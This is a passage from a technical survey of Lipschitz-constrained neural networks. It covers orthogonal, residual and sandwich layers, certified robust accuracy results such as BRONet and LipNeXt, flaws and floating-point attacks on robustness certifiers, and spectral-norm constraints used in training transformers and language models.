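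The reasoning is simple for a square matrix W with no zero singular values. The network can be written as f(x) = h(Wx + b), where h is everything after W. The gradient of f is Wᵀ∇h, which has length 1 only if ∇h has length 1 and lies entirely in output directions where W has singular value 1. Since Wx + b takes every possible value, h is constant along all the other directions, so raising their singular values to 1 does not change f.

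Real classifiers don't meet the theorem's conditions, because they have many scores and training never brings the gradient to length 1 everywhere. The theorem shows that the best possible certified networks don't need unequal singular values. It leaves open whether unequal values hurt networks that fall short of the best possible, or whether they make training easier.

Orthonormal layers can also imitate bounded ones if they are wide enough. To multiply x by 0.5, a network can first turn x into (x, 0) and then apply the row (0.5, 0.866), which has length 1. The same method works for any n×n matrix of norm at most 1, because every such matrix is the top-left block of some 2n×2n orthogonal matrix. One layer pads the input with n zeros, and the next applies the first n rows of the larger matrix. A network with all singular values fixed at 1 can therefore represent the same functions as a bounded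 one, but it may need wider layers.

Equal singular values also remove the looseness that the product bound has when layers stretch different directions. With square orthogonal matrices and GroupSort, the network's derivative is an orthogonal matrix at almost every input, so its spectral norm is 1, which equals the product bound.

### Residual layers can keep ReLU

Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, showed that ReLU works well enough if the layer is residual. Their layers have the form

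y = x − τWᵀReLU(Wx + b), with 0 ≤ τ ≤ 2/‖W‖₂².

An ordinary residual block can double its input, as the bound 1 + L(φ) allows, but this one is 1-Lipschitz. Let Δx be the difference between two inputs and Δw the difference between the two ReLU outputs. ReLU never moves a number further than its input moved, or in the opposite direction, so ‖Δw‖² ≤ Δwᵀ(WΔx). Then

‖Δy‖² = ‖Δx‖² − 2τΔwᵀ(WΔx) + τ²‖WᵀΔw‖² ≤ ‖Δx‖² − τ(2 − τ‖W‖₂²)‖Δw‖²,

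which is at most ‖Δx‖².

In one dimension with W = 1, b = 0 and τ = 2, the layer computes x − 2ReLU(x) = −|x|, the function that bounded ReLU layers can't represent. With more inputs and a single unit, it folds space along a plane, leaving points on one side unchanged and applying a Householder reflection to the others, so the gradient keeps its length everywhere.

With W = (−1, 1)/√2 and τ = 2, the layer also sorts, turning (x₁, x₂) into (max, min), which is GroupSort with a group of two. This is the key step in the proof by Murari and colleagues. If two networks compute f and g, one more residual layer yields their maximum and minimum. A family of 1-Lipschitz functions can approximate every scalar 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded region if it is closed under maximum and minimum and, for any two points, includes a function that takes any two values there that the 1-Lipschitz bound permits.

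The paper's first theorem has a gap in practice because it leaves the matrix at the start of the network unbounded and requires the whole network to be 1-Lipschitz, which no formula enforces. The paper suggests a penalty during training. A second theorem closes the gap by inserting norm-limited linear maps between the residual layers. Every layer then has a simple limit, and the result holds even with a fixed number of hidden units.

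### Layers that don't hold every singular value at one

A classifier has to discard most of what is in an image, since two photographs of cats should get similar scores. Orthogonal layers can do this only where the network narrows, because a square orthogonal layer drops no directions. Luo and colleagues explain that a wide matrix with orthonormal rows preserves lengths in some directions and sends the rest to zero. A layer that turns 512 features into 10 scores therefore drops 502 directions.

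Residual layers can discard information at any width. With τ = 1 in the one-dimensional example, the layer computes x − ReLU(x), which leaves negative numbers unchanged and maps positive ones to zero. Training can produce a W for which the layer maps positive values to zero in some directions and reflects them in others.

*Almost-orthogonal layers* (AOL), which Prach and Lampert introduced in 2022, limit the norm with a cheap rescaling. For a free matrix T, they compute

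W = TD^(−1/2),

where D is diagonal and its i-th entry is the sum of the absolute values in row i of TᵀT. For any vector z, the sum of |TᵀT|ᵢⱼ|zᵢ||zⱼ| over all i and j is at most zᵀDz, because |zᵢ||zⱼ| ≤ (zᵢ² + zⱼ²)/2. Hence ‖Tz‖² ≤ zᵀDz, and putting z = D^(−1/2)y gives ‖Wy‖ ≤ ‖y‖.

If the columns of T are perpendicular, W has orthonormal columns. Otherwise some singular values of W fall below 1. For example, if T has columns (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the singular values of W are 1 and 0.5. CPL and SLL are related residual layers from the same period. CPL is the layer above with τ = 2/‖W‖₂², and SLL replaces τ with a diagonal matrix of the AOL type.

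These layers can have unequal singular values, but training seems to make the values nearly equal. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) report in *LipNeXt* that AOL, CPL and SLL layers end training nearly orthogonal even when they don't start that way. This fits the argument about gradient length, since a training objective that rewards wide margins also penalises any loss of gradient length.

Bernd Prach and colleagues compared such layers with orthogonal ones in 2024, measuring memory, speed and certified robust accuracy. According to Brau and colleagues, the comparison showed that residual terms improve performance. They do not name an overall winner because the best choice depends on the available memory and computing time, the architecture and the radius to certify.

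More recent results come from networks of similar size that use different layers. Lai and colleagues, who developed BRONet in 2025, trained these networks on CIFAR with extra images from a generative model, and Hu and colleagues reprint the results. The certified columns use a radius of 36/255, or 0.141.

| Layer | Singular values | Parameters | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 certified | CIFAR-100 certified |
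| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LOT | all 1 | 59M | 85.7% | 76.4% | 47.6% |
| Cholesky | all 1 | 68M | 85.4% | 76.6% | 47.4% |
| Cayley | all 1 | 68M | 86.7% | 77.7% | 48.7% |
| SOC | all 1 | 83M | 86.6% | 78.2% | 48.9% |
| BRO | all 1 | 68M | 87.2% | 78.3% | 49.1% |
| SLL | at most 1 | 83M | 85.6% | 76.8% | 47.6% |
| Penalty on estimated norms | free | 83M | 86.7% | 78.1% | 48.9% |

The five orthogonal constructions span almost two points on CIFAR-10, while the gap between the best of them and the network with free singular values is 0.2 points, or 20 test images. SLL ranks in the lower half but ahead of two orthogonal layers. The choice of orthogonal construction therefore matters about as much as whether the matrices are orthogonal at all.

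None of these layers trains the singular values of an explicit UΣVᵀ, so the table is only indirect evidence about the bounded SVD parameterisation. It gives no sign that a bounded SVD layer would do better than an orthogonal one on this task.

Without extra data, AOL certified 49.0% of CIFAR-10 images at the larger radius of 108/255, while orthogonal networks of the same generation certified 32% to 36%. Its ordinary accuracy was 71.6%, a few points lower than theirs. Prach and Lampert also changed the training objective by adding a temperature that favours large radii, so the layer may account for little of the gain in certified accuracy.

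### Bounding neighbouring layers together

Limiting every matrix to norm 1 is stricter than necessary, because it forbids pairs of layers that are 1-Lipschitz together, where one layer stretches a direction and the next shrinks it back.

A tighter bound uses known properties of the activation functions between the layers. For ReLU, the change Δwᵢ in a unit's output and the change Δvᵢ in its input satisfy (Δwᵢ)² ≤ Δwᵢ·Δvᵢ. A method called LipSDP multiplies each of these inequalities by a non-negative number, adds them up, and looks for the multipliers that prove ‖Δy‖ ≤ L‖Δx‖ for the whole network with the smallest L. This is a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem over matrices that must have no negative eigenvalues. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) describes the method as tighter than the product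 of norms. But LipSDP's running time grows with the cube of the number of units, and the problem stops being convex when the weights are also unknown, as they are during training.

*Sandwich layers*, from *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, satisfy such a condition by construction. A layer computes

y = √2 AᵀΨ σ(√2 Ψ⁻¹Bx + b), with AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I,

where σ is the activation function and Ψ is a diagonal matrix of positive trained numbers. The Cayley transform produces A and B together from free parameters, as described earlier for W = 2AᵀB, which is what the layer becomes if σ does nothing.

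The proof takes a few lines. Let u = BᵀΨΔw. Because AAᵀ = I − BBᵀ,

‖Δy‖² = 2‖ΨΔw‖² − 2‖u‖².

Multiplying each unit's inequality by the square of its entry in Ψ and adding gives ‖ΨΔw‖² ≤ √2 uᵀΔx. Therefore

‖Δy‖² ≤ 2√2 uᵀΔx − 2‖u‖² = ‖Δx‖² − ‖Δx − √2u‖² ≤ ‖Δx‖².

The individual matrices in this layer can have norms above 1. With Ψ = I, B = diag(0.9, 0.3) and A = diag(0.436, 0.954), the inner matrix √2B has norm 1.27 and the outer matrix √2Aᵀ has norm 1.35. Multiplying these norms gives a Lipschitz bound of 1.72, yet the layer is 1-Lipschitz. When two such layers are stacked, the matrix between their activation functions can have a norm of almost 2.

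This freedom seems to save parameters. On CIFAR-100, a Sandwich network with 26 million parameters certified 35.3% of images at 36/255, and an SLL network with 236 million certified 36.7%. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the Sandwich network certified 24.7% with 39 million parameters and SLL 23.2% with 1.1 billion. Networks with orthogonal layers have since overtaken both.

*LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* extends the idea to residual blocks with several inner layers. With two inner layers, a block computes

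y = Hx + B·σ(C₂·σ(C₁x + b₁) + b₂).

The method writes the condition for the whole block as one large matrix that must have no negative eigenvalues, and factors it as LDLᵀ, with L triangular and D block-diagonal. The condition holds if no diagonal block of D has a negative eigenvalue. This gives each weight matrix its own limit, which depends on the weight matrices before it.

Suppose that H = 0 and the limit for the block is 1. Then C₁ can have norm up to √2. The next block of D is D₂ = 2I − C₁C₁ᵀ, and the method limits C₂D₂^(−1/2) to norm √2. If the matrices are single numbers, C₂ can be at most 0.79 when C₁ = 1.3 (so D₂ = 0.31) and at most 1.87 when C₁ = 0.5. With only one inner layer, the condition becomes BᵀB + C₁C₁ᵀ ≤ 2I, which the matrices of a Sandwich layer with Ψ = I satisfy with equality.

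The derivation contains a mistake when H is not zero. In the last step it squares a sum of two terms, one from H and one from the final inner matrix, and leaves out the cross terms. The resulting formulas allow blocks that break the limit. With single numbers and a limit of 1, they permit H = 0.5, C₁ = 0.866, C₂ = 1 and B = 0.735. For positive x, ReLU and no biases, the block then computes

y = 0.5x + 0.735 · 1 · 0.866x = 1.136x.

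With the missing terms restored, B could be at most 0.502 and the slope would be at most 0.935. The paper reports accuracy gains of 3% to 13% over SLL on 121 small tabular data sets. Unless the program used for those experiments differs from the printed formulas, its certificates are not valid. A network that can exceed its limit also has an unfair advantage over SLL.

### Certified accuracy from BRONet to LipNeXt

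BRONet's layers generalise the Householder reflection. A reflection I − 2vvᵀ/‖v‖² reverses one direction, while BRONet's formula,

I − 2T(TᵀT)⁻¹Tᵀ,

reverses every direction spanned by the columns of T at once. The result is orthogonal for any T with independent columns, and the inverse is small if T has few columns. For convolutions, BRONet applies the formula separately at each frequency of the Fourier transform. This requires complex numbers in both directions of training, and Hu and colleagues estimate that it takes about as much memory and computation as 64-bit arithmetic.

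LipNeXt uses no convolutions. Each block multiplies the channels at every position by an orthogonal matrix R, moves some of the resulting channels one position up, down, left or right, and multiplies by Rᵀ. It then applies another orthogonal matrix M, adds a bias, and takes the absolute value of some channels while leaving the rest unchanged. Each step preserves lengths or distances, and none increases distances.

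Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on one channel, with windows that wrap around the edges, preserves lengths only if its kernel has a single nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a kernel only shifts the image and perhaps flips its sign, which is why the shift replaces a convolution. The absolute value can replace GroupSort because rotating a pair of channels by 45°, taking the absolute value of one and rotating back gives their maximum and minimum.

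The table shows certified robust accuracy at a radius of 36/255, with the number of parameters in brackets. "Generated" means the training set also included images from a diffusion model. The figures for SLL, Sandwich and BRONet are those that Hu and colleagues cite.

| Network | Extra images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SLL | none | 64.8% (236M) | 36.7% (236M) | 23.2% (1.1B) | |
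| Sandwich | none | | 35.3% (26M) | 24.7% (39M) | |
| BRONet | none | 70.6% (68M) | 40.2% (68M) | 29.0% (75M) | 37.6% (86M) |
| LipNeXt, smaller | none | 71.2% (64M) | 41.3% (64M) | 32.0% (64M) | 40.3% (1B) |
| LipNeXt, larger | none | 73.2% (256M) | 44.1% (256M) | 35.0% (256M) | 41.2% (2B) |
| BRONet | generated | 78.3% (68M) | 49.1% (68M) | | 40.7% (86M) |
| LipNeXt | generated | 81.7% (512M) | 55.2% (512M) | | |

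At similar size and without extra images, LipNeXt scores about one point higher than BRONet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and three points higher on Tiny ImageNet. LipNeXt's larger gains come with more parameters. On ImageNet, BRONet trained with generated images is within half a point of a LipNeXt that has 23 times as many parameters but was trained without generated images. Nobody has reported ImageNet results for the two at the same size and with the same data.

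LipNeXt does improve with size, though. In tests on 400 ImageNet classes at a much larger radius of 1, widening a 32-layer network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding layers helped less, and accuracy barely changed beyond 64 layers. On the full ImageNet at radius 1, the largest LipNeXt reached 22.4% certified accuracy, compared with 14.2% for LiResNet, an earlier network with 51 million parameters.

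Robustness still lowers ordinary accuracy. The two-billion-parameter network classified 57.0% of ImageNet images correctly, and the best CIFAR-10 network reached 92.7%. A radius of 36/255 is also small, equivalent to changing a single colour value by 36 levels out of 255.

### How LipNeXt keeps its matrices orthogonal

LipNeXt stores each orthogonal matrix X directly, without a formula that produces it from free numbers. As in the recurrent networks that used Cayley updates, each training step rotates the matrix:

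X_new = X · exp(Δ).

Here Δ is skew-symmetric, and the optimiser computes it from the part of the gradient tangent to the set of orthogonal matrices. Exact exponentials would take too long for matrices with thousands of rows, but Δ is small because large networks train with small learning rates. LipNeXt therefore truncates the series I + Δ + Δ²/2 + … at a point that depends on the Frobenius norm of Δ. It keeps terms up to Δ² when the norm is below 0.05, up to Δ³ when it is below 0.25 and up to Δ⁴ when it is below 1, and otherwise uses the exact exponential. The whole update adds at most five matrix multiplications.

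Cutting the series short makes X slightly non-orthogonal. If Δ rotates a plane by a small angle θ, stopping at Δ² stretches vectors in that plane by a factor of about 1 + θ⁴/8, while stopping at Δ³ or Δ⁴ shrinks them slightly. At the threshold of 0.05, θ is at most 0.035 and the stretch is at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ per step. Even 10,000 steps in the same plane would stretch a vector by only 0.2%.

To stop these errors from building up, LipNeXt computes the SVD X = UΣVᵀ at the end of every epoch and replaces X with UVᵀ, the nearest orthogonal matrix. This resembles Jia's once-per-epoch clipping, except that it sets every singular value to one instead of keeping them within a band, and the matrix drifts much less between corrections. LipNeXt also regularly moves each matrix back to halfway along its recent path, which makes training more stable. It does this by halving the sum of the recent Δs instead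 of averaging the matrices, because the average of two different orthogonal matrices is not orthogonal.

On a machine with eight H100 processors, LipNeXt's one-billion-parameter network took 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet, while BRONet took 10.5 minutes with 86 million parameters. Much of this speed comes from two differences. LipNeXt's arithmetic is simple enough to run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, and it doesn't have to compute a parameterisation and backpropagate through it at each step.

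### Certificates that are wrong

A certificate is meant to be a mathematical proof, but bugs in the program that issues it can make it wrong. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found three ways to make a published certifier by Leino and colleagues certify predictions that were not robust.

The most dramatic example uses a bug in power iteration. In each round, the program divides a vector by its length plus 10⁻⁹, a term added to avoid dividing by zero. When a layer's weights are tiny, the vector's length is smaller than 10⁻⁹, so the division leaves the vector with a length below 1 and the estimated norm comes out too low. For a layer whose only weight is 10⁻⁵, the program returned 9.43 × 10⁻⁶.

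Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST classifier, with 98.45% accuracy and no special robustness. They then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last, which leaves the network's predictions and true sensitivity essentially unchanged. After enough rounds, the certifier reported a certified robust accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58, but they found successful attacks within that radius for 8,682 of the images it had certified. They deliberately rescaled the network to trigger a bug in the certifier, so the result doesn't show how accurate certificates are for networks trained in good faith.

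The certifier also approved every input whose scores were all equal, at any radius, although such an input lies exactly on the decision boundary. An attacker who knows the weights can search for one. For extremely small weights, rounding reduced the computed Lipschitz constant to zero, which made every prediction look perfectly robust.

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language whose compiler checks proofs about the code. The new program uses exact fractions instead of rounded numbers, and Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. On three networks without bias terms, it certified almost as many images as the flawed program. The difference in certified robust accuracy was 0.01 points on MNIST and 0.22 on CIFAR-10. But exact arithmetic is slow, and bounding the norms of the CIFAR-10 network took 19 hours.

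An SVD form with a limit on Σ would remove the errors in estimating norms, because the program can read the largest singular value directly, however small it is. The rescaling trick would also fail, because repeatedly doubling the last layer would soon push its singular values above the limit. A user who receives weights from someone else still has to check that U and V are orthogonal and that the stored W equals UΣVᵀ.

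The form doesn't prevent the mistake with equal scores, which occurs after the Lipschitz constant is known. It also doesn't prevent errors from a wrong derivation, as in the LDLT formulas, or from computing the norm for wrap-around windows when the network pads with zeros.

Rounding inside the network is harder to deal with. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, points out that a network running in floating-point arithmetic isn't Lipschitz. Two nearly identical inputs can round to different values, so the ratio of output distance to input distance has no limit. The verified certifier assumes exact arithmetic in the network, so its proof does not cover the program that people run.

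The effect is tiny in ordinary networks. Murray found false certificates for all three networks that Tobler and colleagues had tested, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ in 32-bit arithmetic. A search at the normal radii, restricted to images with ordinary 8-bit pixel values, found none.

An attacker who supplies the weights can make the rounding errors much larger. Murray added a bias of one million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network, and a bias in the output layer that cancels it. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding such large numbers to small ones makes the rounding errors about a million times larger. The network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, and the verified certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 at radius 0.3. For 24 of those, Murray found another image within the radius that the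 network classified differently. The same attack produced 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10.

Limiting singular values offers no defence, because biases have no effect on any layer's norm. Murray's remedy is to require a wider margin. The gap between the scores must exceed the usual threshold plus a proven bound on how far rounding can move the scores anywhere within the radius. A second version tightens that bound by also running the network in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment. These are the certified robust accuracies for 32-bit networks:

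| Data set | Radius | Assuming exact arithmetic | Covering rounding | Covering rounding, with 64-bit measurements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 0.1 | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

The loss is small except on CIFAR-10. Murray attributes the exception to the data, whose input vectors are long compared with the radius, so rounding errors are large compared with the margin. A network with the same architecture lost only about one point on a set of handwritten characters. The correction causes no loss in 64-bit arithmetic. The new certifier also computes the norms of the CIFAR-10 network in 19.5 seconds instead of 19 hours, by running Gram iteration in 64-bit arithmetic and tracking its rounding errors.

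In 16-bit arithmetic, Murray's method certified no inputs. The method needs the number of inputs to a layer, multiplied by the relative rounding error, to be well below 1. Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt in bfloat16, where the relative error is up to 1/256, so a layer with 4,096 channels would give a product of 16. Their certificates assume exact arithmetic, and extending them to cover rounding with Murray's method would require running the trained network in a more precise format.

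## 2021 to 2026: transformers and language models

LipNeXt gets its certificates without attention, the central operation of transformers. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector for each *token* in its input sequence, such as a piece of a word or a patch of an image. In a *self-attention* layer, three weight matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The layer scores every pair of tokens by taking the dot product of one token's query with the other's key and dividing by the square root of their dimension d. The softmax function turns each token's scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The token's output is the weighted average of all the values, multiplied by a fourth matrix.

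### Why limiting the weight matrices is not enough

The problem is that each attention score is a product of two inputs, so its slope grows with them, as the slope of x² does. The softmax doesn't contribute, since Luo and colleagues calculated that its Lipschitz constant is only 1/2.

Suppose three tokens have the single numbers 0, 10 and −10 as their vectors, and every weight matrix is the number 1, so every singular value is 1. The first token's attention scores are all 0, so it weights the three values equally and its output is 0. If that token increases from 0 to 0.1, its scores become 0.01, 1 and −1, its attention weights become 0.25, 0.66 and 0.09, and its output becomes 5.76, which is 58 times the change in the input. If the other two tokens are 100 and −100, raising the first from 0 to 0.01 changes its output by 5,750 times the change in the input.

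Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that the slope of dot-product self-attention has no upper limit. When a token's vector is zero, the slope of its output includes the variance of the tokens in the sequence, which can be arbitrarily large. Shrinking the query and key matrices scales this term down but leaves it unbounded.

### Attention with a finite constant

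Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product in attention with a distance, making the score −‖q − k‖²/√d for query q and key k. This version has a finite Lipschitz constant if the query and key matrices are equal and the values also pass through the query matrix and its transpose. With equal matrices, each token is at distance zero from itself, and a token at distance r gets at most e^(−r²/√d) times as much weight. That factor falls faster than r² grows, so distant tokens can't make the slope arbitrarily large.

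The bound grows with the number of tokens. For one head (a single copy of the attention computation) with d = 64, 1,024 tokens and all matrices of norm 1, it is about 75. The printed formula for Euclidean length seems to be wrong for query matrices with norm above 1, because it includes that norm once but the layer uses the matrix twice. With a single token and a query norm of 2, the layer can stretch its input twice as much as the formula allows.

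They tested the change on predicting the next character of English text. Using the same matrix for queries and keys reduced accuracy slightly. Dividing the layer by its bound reduced it further, and the network then needed 16 layers to reach a loss of 1.029, while an ordinary transformer reached 1.032 with four. But with a fixed learning rate, the ordinary transformer failed to train beyond 10 layers, while both distance-based versions trained stably at 18, the most that fit on one GPU.

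*LipsFormer* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses cosine similarity instead. It divides each query, key and value by √(‖·‖² + ε), so no dot product can exceed 1. The small constant ε is necessary because a tiny movement can reverse the direction of a vector near zero. The resulting bound is proportional to 1/√ε and to the norms of the weight matrices, and its largest term grows with the square of the number of tokens. With ε = 10⁻⁶, 128 tokens, matrices of norm 1 and a multiplier of 12 on the similarities, the bound is about 400 million for a single layer.

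They also replaced layer normalisation, which divides a vector by its standard deviation, so its slope is unbounded as that deviation approaches zero. Their substitute only subtracts the mean. They changed each residual block to x + αf(x), with α small. If a network has M blocks, α = 1/M and every f has a Lipschitz constant of at most κ, the network's constant is at most (1 + κ/M)ᴹ, which is less than e^κ at any depth.

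LipsFormer limits the norms of its feed-forward and convolutional matrices only at the start of training, by dividing each matrix by its largest singular value, so the bound doesn't apply to the trained network. On ImageNet, the smallest LipsFormer reached 81.6% accuracy after 100 epochs both with this step and with standard random initialisation. Training diverged when dot-product attention was put back, and never converged with layer normalisation. The full version reached 83.5% without learning-rate warm-up, compared with 82.7% for the transformer it was based on.

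Ordinary dot-product attention also has a finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs stay within a fixed range. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) calls this a minor restriction because a model has only finitely many possible inputs. But a finite constant can still be enormous, as Kim and colleagues pointed out. The range of inputs to each layer also depends on the weights of the layers before it, so limiting the singular values of those weights is useful again because it bounds how large the inputs can become.

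### Capping singular values without an SVD

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, built a transformer on this idea. They measure a token's vector by its root mean square (RMS), which is its Euclidean length divided by √d, and a whole sequence by its largest token. If the layer divides the scores by d instead of √d, the constant of attention is at most

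max(1, ‖v‖ · max(‖q‖, ‖k‖)),

where the norms are the largest RMS values of the values, queries and keys. If none of them exceeds 1, attention is 1-Lipschitz with respect to its queries, keys and values.

Researchers have kept weight matrices bounded by correcting them after every step of Muon, an optimiser introduced in 2024. Muon takes a running average of the gradients, with SVD UΣVᵀ, and replaces it with approximately UVᵀ using only matrix multiplications. All the singular values of an update are then close to the learning rate η, so one step can raise a singular value of a weight matrix W by at most about η.

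When each update has a norm of at most η, ordinary weight decay puts a strict limit on the norm of a weight matrix W. Weight decay multiplies W by 1 − λη at each step, so a norm of w becomes at most w(1 − λη) + η after the update. This bound equals w when w = 1/λ, so a matrix that starts below 1/λ stays below it. With λ = 0.1, the limit is 10.

Weight decay shrinks all the singular values in the same proportion, while a cap should affect only the large ones. Newhouse and colleagues approximated a cap with polynomials such as W − αWWᵀW, which, like the Parseval update, change the singular values without computing them. Their *soft cap* replaces each singular value σ with τ = σ − ασ³, then replaces τ with τ + ατ³. The two changes nearly cancel for small σ but not for large σ. If the limit is 1 and the learning rate η is 0.1, a training step can raise a singular value to 1.1. With α = 0.159,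 the soft cap takes 1.1 back to 1.0 and moves 0.5 only to 0.498. They proved that for any learning rate there is a smallest α that keeps W within its limit, and their program finds it by solving a quartic equation.

Their *hard cap* uses the identity min(c, σ) = ½(c + σ − |c − σ|) and gets the absolute value from Muon's method for computing UVᵀ. It approximates the exact cap more closely, but its error doesn't shrink with the learning rate, so errors can build up late in training.

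They compared these methods on a small image classifier for CIFAR-10. Spectral normalisation and both caps, which let the singular values vary below the limit, came within one percentage point of the accuracy of ordinary training. Pushing every singular value towards the same number was less accurate, but still came within four points of ordinary training.

### What the bound costs a language model

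Newhouse and colleagues first trained a transformer with two million parameters to predict the next character of Shakespeare's text. With a proved bound below 2, it reached a loss of 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a larger published model that may have been poorly tuned.

They then trained a model with 145 million parameters on web text. They removed layer normalisation and the other usual stabilisers, and made each residual block a weighted average of its input and the inner function's output, so a 1-Lipschitz inner function gives a 1-Lipschitz block. The limits are stated in RMS norms, so for a square matrix they limit the spectral norm.

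| Limit per matrix | Method | Proved bound | Next-token accuracy | Largest activation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | spectral normalisation | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| 8 | hard cap | 10¹⁰⁵ | 34.8% | 71 |
| 8 | soft cap | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| 8 | spectral normalisation | 10¹³⁴ | 36.2% | 103 |
| 16 | spectral normalisation | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |
| none | same network | none | diverged | |
| none | ordinary transformer | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |

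The model that matched the ordinary transformer needed four times as much training text, and its bound is too large to be useful. Most of the bound's size comes from attention. The bound on each attention layer contains a product of two activation sizes, and the bounds on those sizes are products over all the earlier layers, so the exponent grows roughly with the square of the depth. At a limit of 16, a single feed-forward block can raise the activation bound about tenfold, yet no activation measured in that model exceeded 160. At a limit of 1, the activations can't grow, so the bound stays small, but accuracy falls by almost half.

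The limits were also not strict in the models with bounds of 10 and 10²⁶⁴, because those used spectral normalisation with two rounds of power iteration. Unlike the soft cap, this method has no proof that the limits hold. The norms ended up about 10% above the limits, so the bound has to be calculated from the measured norms.

In the same table, the paper's version of LipsFormer, retrained as a language model, has a bound of 10¹³⁰ and an accuracy of 30.1%. That bound is probably too low, because the calculation uses the dimension of an attention head, 128, in place of the number of tokens in Qi and colleagues' formula.

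### Optimisers that bound the weights

Several groups have since built limits on the weights into the optimiser, to make training steadier or faster rather than to obtain certificates. *Enhancing LLM Training via Spectral Clipping* (2026) clips the singular values of each update and proves that this, combined with weight decay, amounts to minimising the loss under a limit on the spectral norm of W. By the argument above, clipping at c with decay λ gives a limit of c/λ. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) clips the singular values of the weights themselves, by computing an SVD of each matrix after every update. Jia's Singular Value Bounding does the same at long intervals. An SVD is slow on GPUs.

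An, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Manifold Constraints in LLM Pre-training*, tested what manifold constraints contribute. After every step, their optimiser rescales each matrix to a fixed spectral norm or a fixed Frobenius norm. They trained a language model with 330 million parameters after removing the trainable normalisation layers. At the highest learning rate, the Muon optimiser diverged, while both constrained versions kept training. At each method's best learning rate, the loss was 2.739 with a fixed spectral norm, 2.758 with a fixed Frobenius norm and 2.813 with Muon.

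With the normalisation layers restored, the exact limit barely mattered. The perplexity of a 600-million-parameter model stayed between 15.28 and 15.31 when the limit was multiplied by five, because those layers learn to rescale the weight matrices' outputs. Constrained training still beat Muon on models of up to 1.2 billion parameters and made weight decay unnecessary. Limits on the weights therefore steady training, but normalisation layers, which most transformers already have, provide much of the same effect.

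*Manifold Muon* is stricter and keeps every singular value at 1. Finding each update requires an inner loop. *Different Layers, Different Manifolds* (2026) used 20 steps of this loop when it applied the method to a model the size of GPT-2 small. *Muon on the Stiefel Manifold Admits an Exact Closed-Form Update* (2026) replaces the loop with a formula.

The largest test of such strict constraints found no benefit. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 ways of using orthogonal matrices in training models with 360 million to 3.1 billion parameters. The group, which includes the developers of LipNeXt, divided each weight matrix into blocks of d rows and made the rows within a block perpendicular. With d = 1, no rows have to be perpendicular, and each row is a vector of length 1 times a trained number.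 The table shows how much higher the loss was than at d = 1, in thousandths. The constrained versions use d = 32.

| Weights | 360M | 1.3B | 3.1B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unconstrained, trained with Muon | +13 | +13 | +12 |
| Perpendicular rows, each with a trained length | +5.2 | +1.9 | +0.8 |
| Perpendicular rows times a positive definite matrix | −0.2 | −1.0 | −0.3 |
| Manifold Muon | +35.5 | +27.6 | |

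Larger blocks did worse. Controlling the length of each row was enough to beat Muon, but it limits the spectral norm only loosely, as with the normalised rows of Mujkanovic and colleagues. A matrix with 1,000 rows of length 1 can still have a spectral norm of 31.6.

Hu and colleagues also re-examined earlier reports of gains from orthogonality. The method in *Reparameterized LLM Training via Orthogonal Equivalence Transformation* had beaten a standard optimiser, but the released code stored the weights trained with that optimiser in 16-bit numbers. When Hu and colleagues stored them in 32 bits, the method's advantage shrank from 0.031 to 0.009, and with longer training it reversed.

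### Language models in the form UΣVᵀ

One of the 14 variants was the SVD form, with both factors orthogonal and the singular values trained. Hu and colleagues found that it recovered almost none of what the orthogonality constraint loses, even though it can represent every matrix. The version with a positive definite matrix did recover the loss.

The blocked directions described earlier, which arise if the singular values all start equal, may be the reason. A positive definite factor that starts at the identity can move in every direction at once. Hu and colleagues don't test this explanation. Their singular values also had no upper limit, so the experiment is better evidence of how the form trains than of what a bound does.

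Their factors stayed orthogonal throughout. Each step moves an orthogonal factor Q to a matrix A with a small error E = AAᵀ − I. Multiplying A by (I + E)^(−1/2) would remove the error exactly, and the program approximates this by using the first terms of the series for (I + E)^(−1/2). For a step of spectral norm 0.1, the remaining error is about 5 × 10⁻¹¹, smaller than 32-bit rounding error.

In *Can Overparameterization with SVD speed up training?*, a post on the website of the company Ceramic, Liu, Costello and Darve (2025) put the attention matrices of a one-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in the form USVᵀ. They started with orthogonal factors and trained them freely, but in some runs restored their orthogonality every 128 steps. They report that these corrections often made training less stable, and suspect that the optimiser's running averages no longer suited the corrected factors.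 Keeping the factors exactly orthogonal at every step avoids such sudden corrections.

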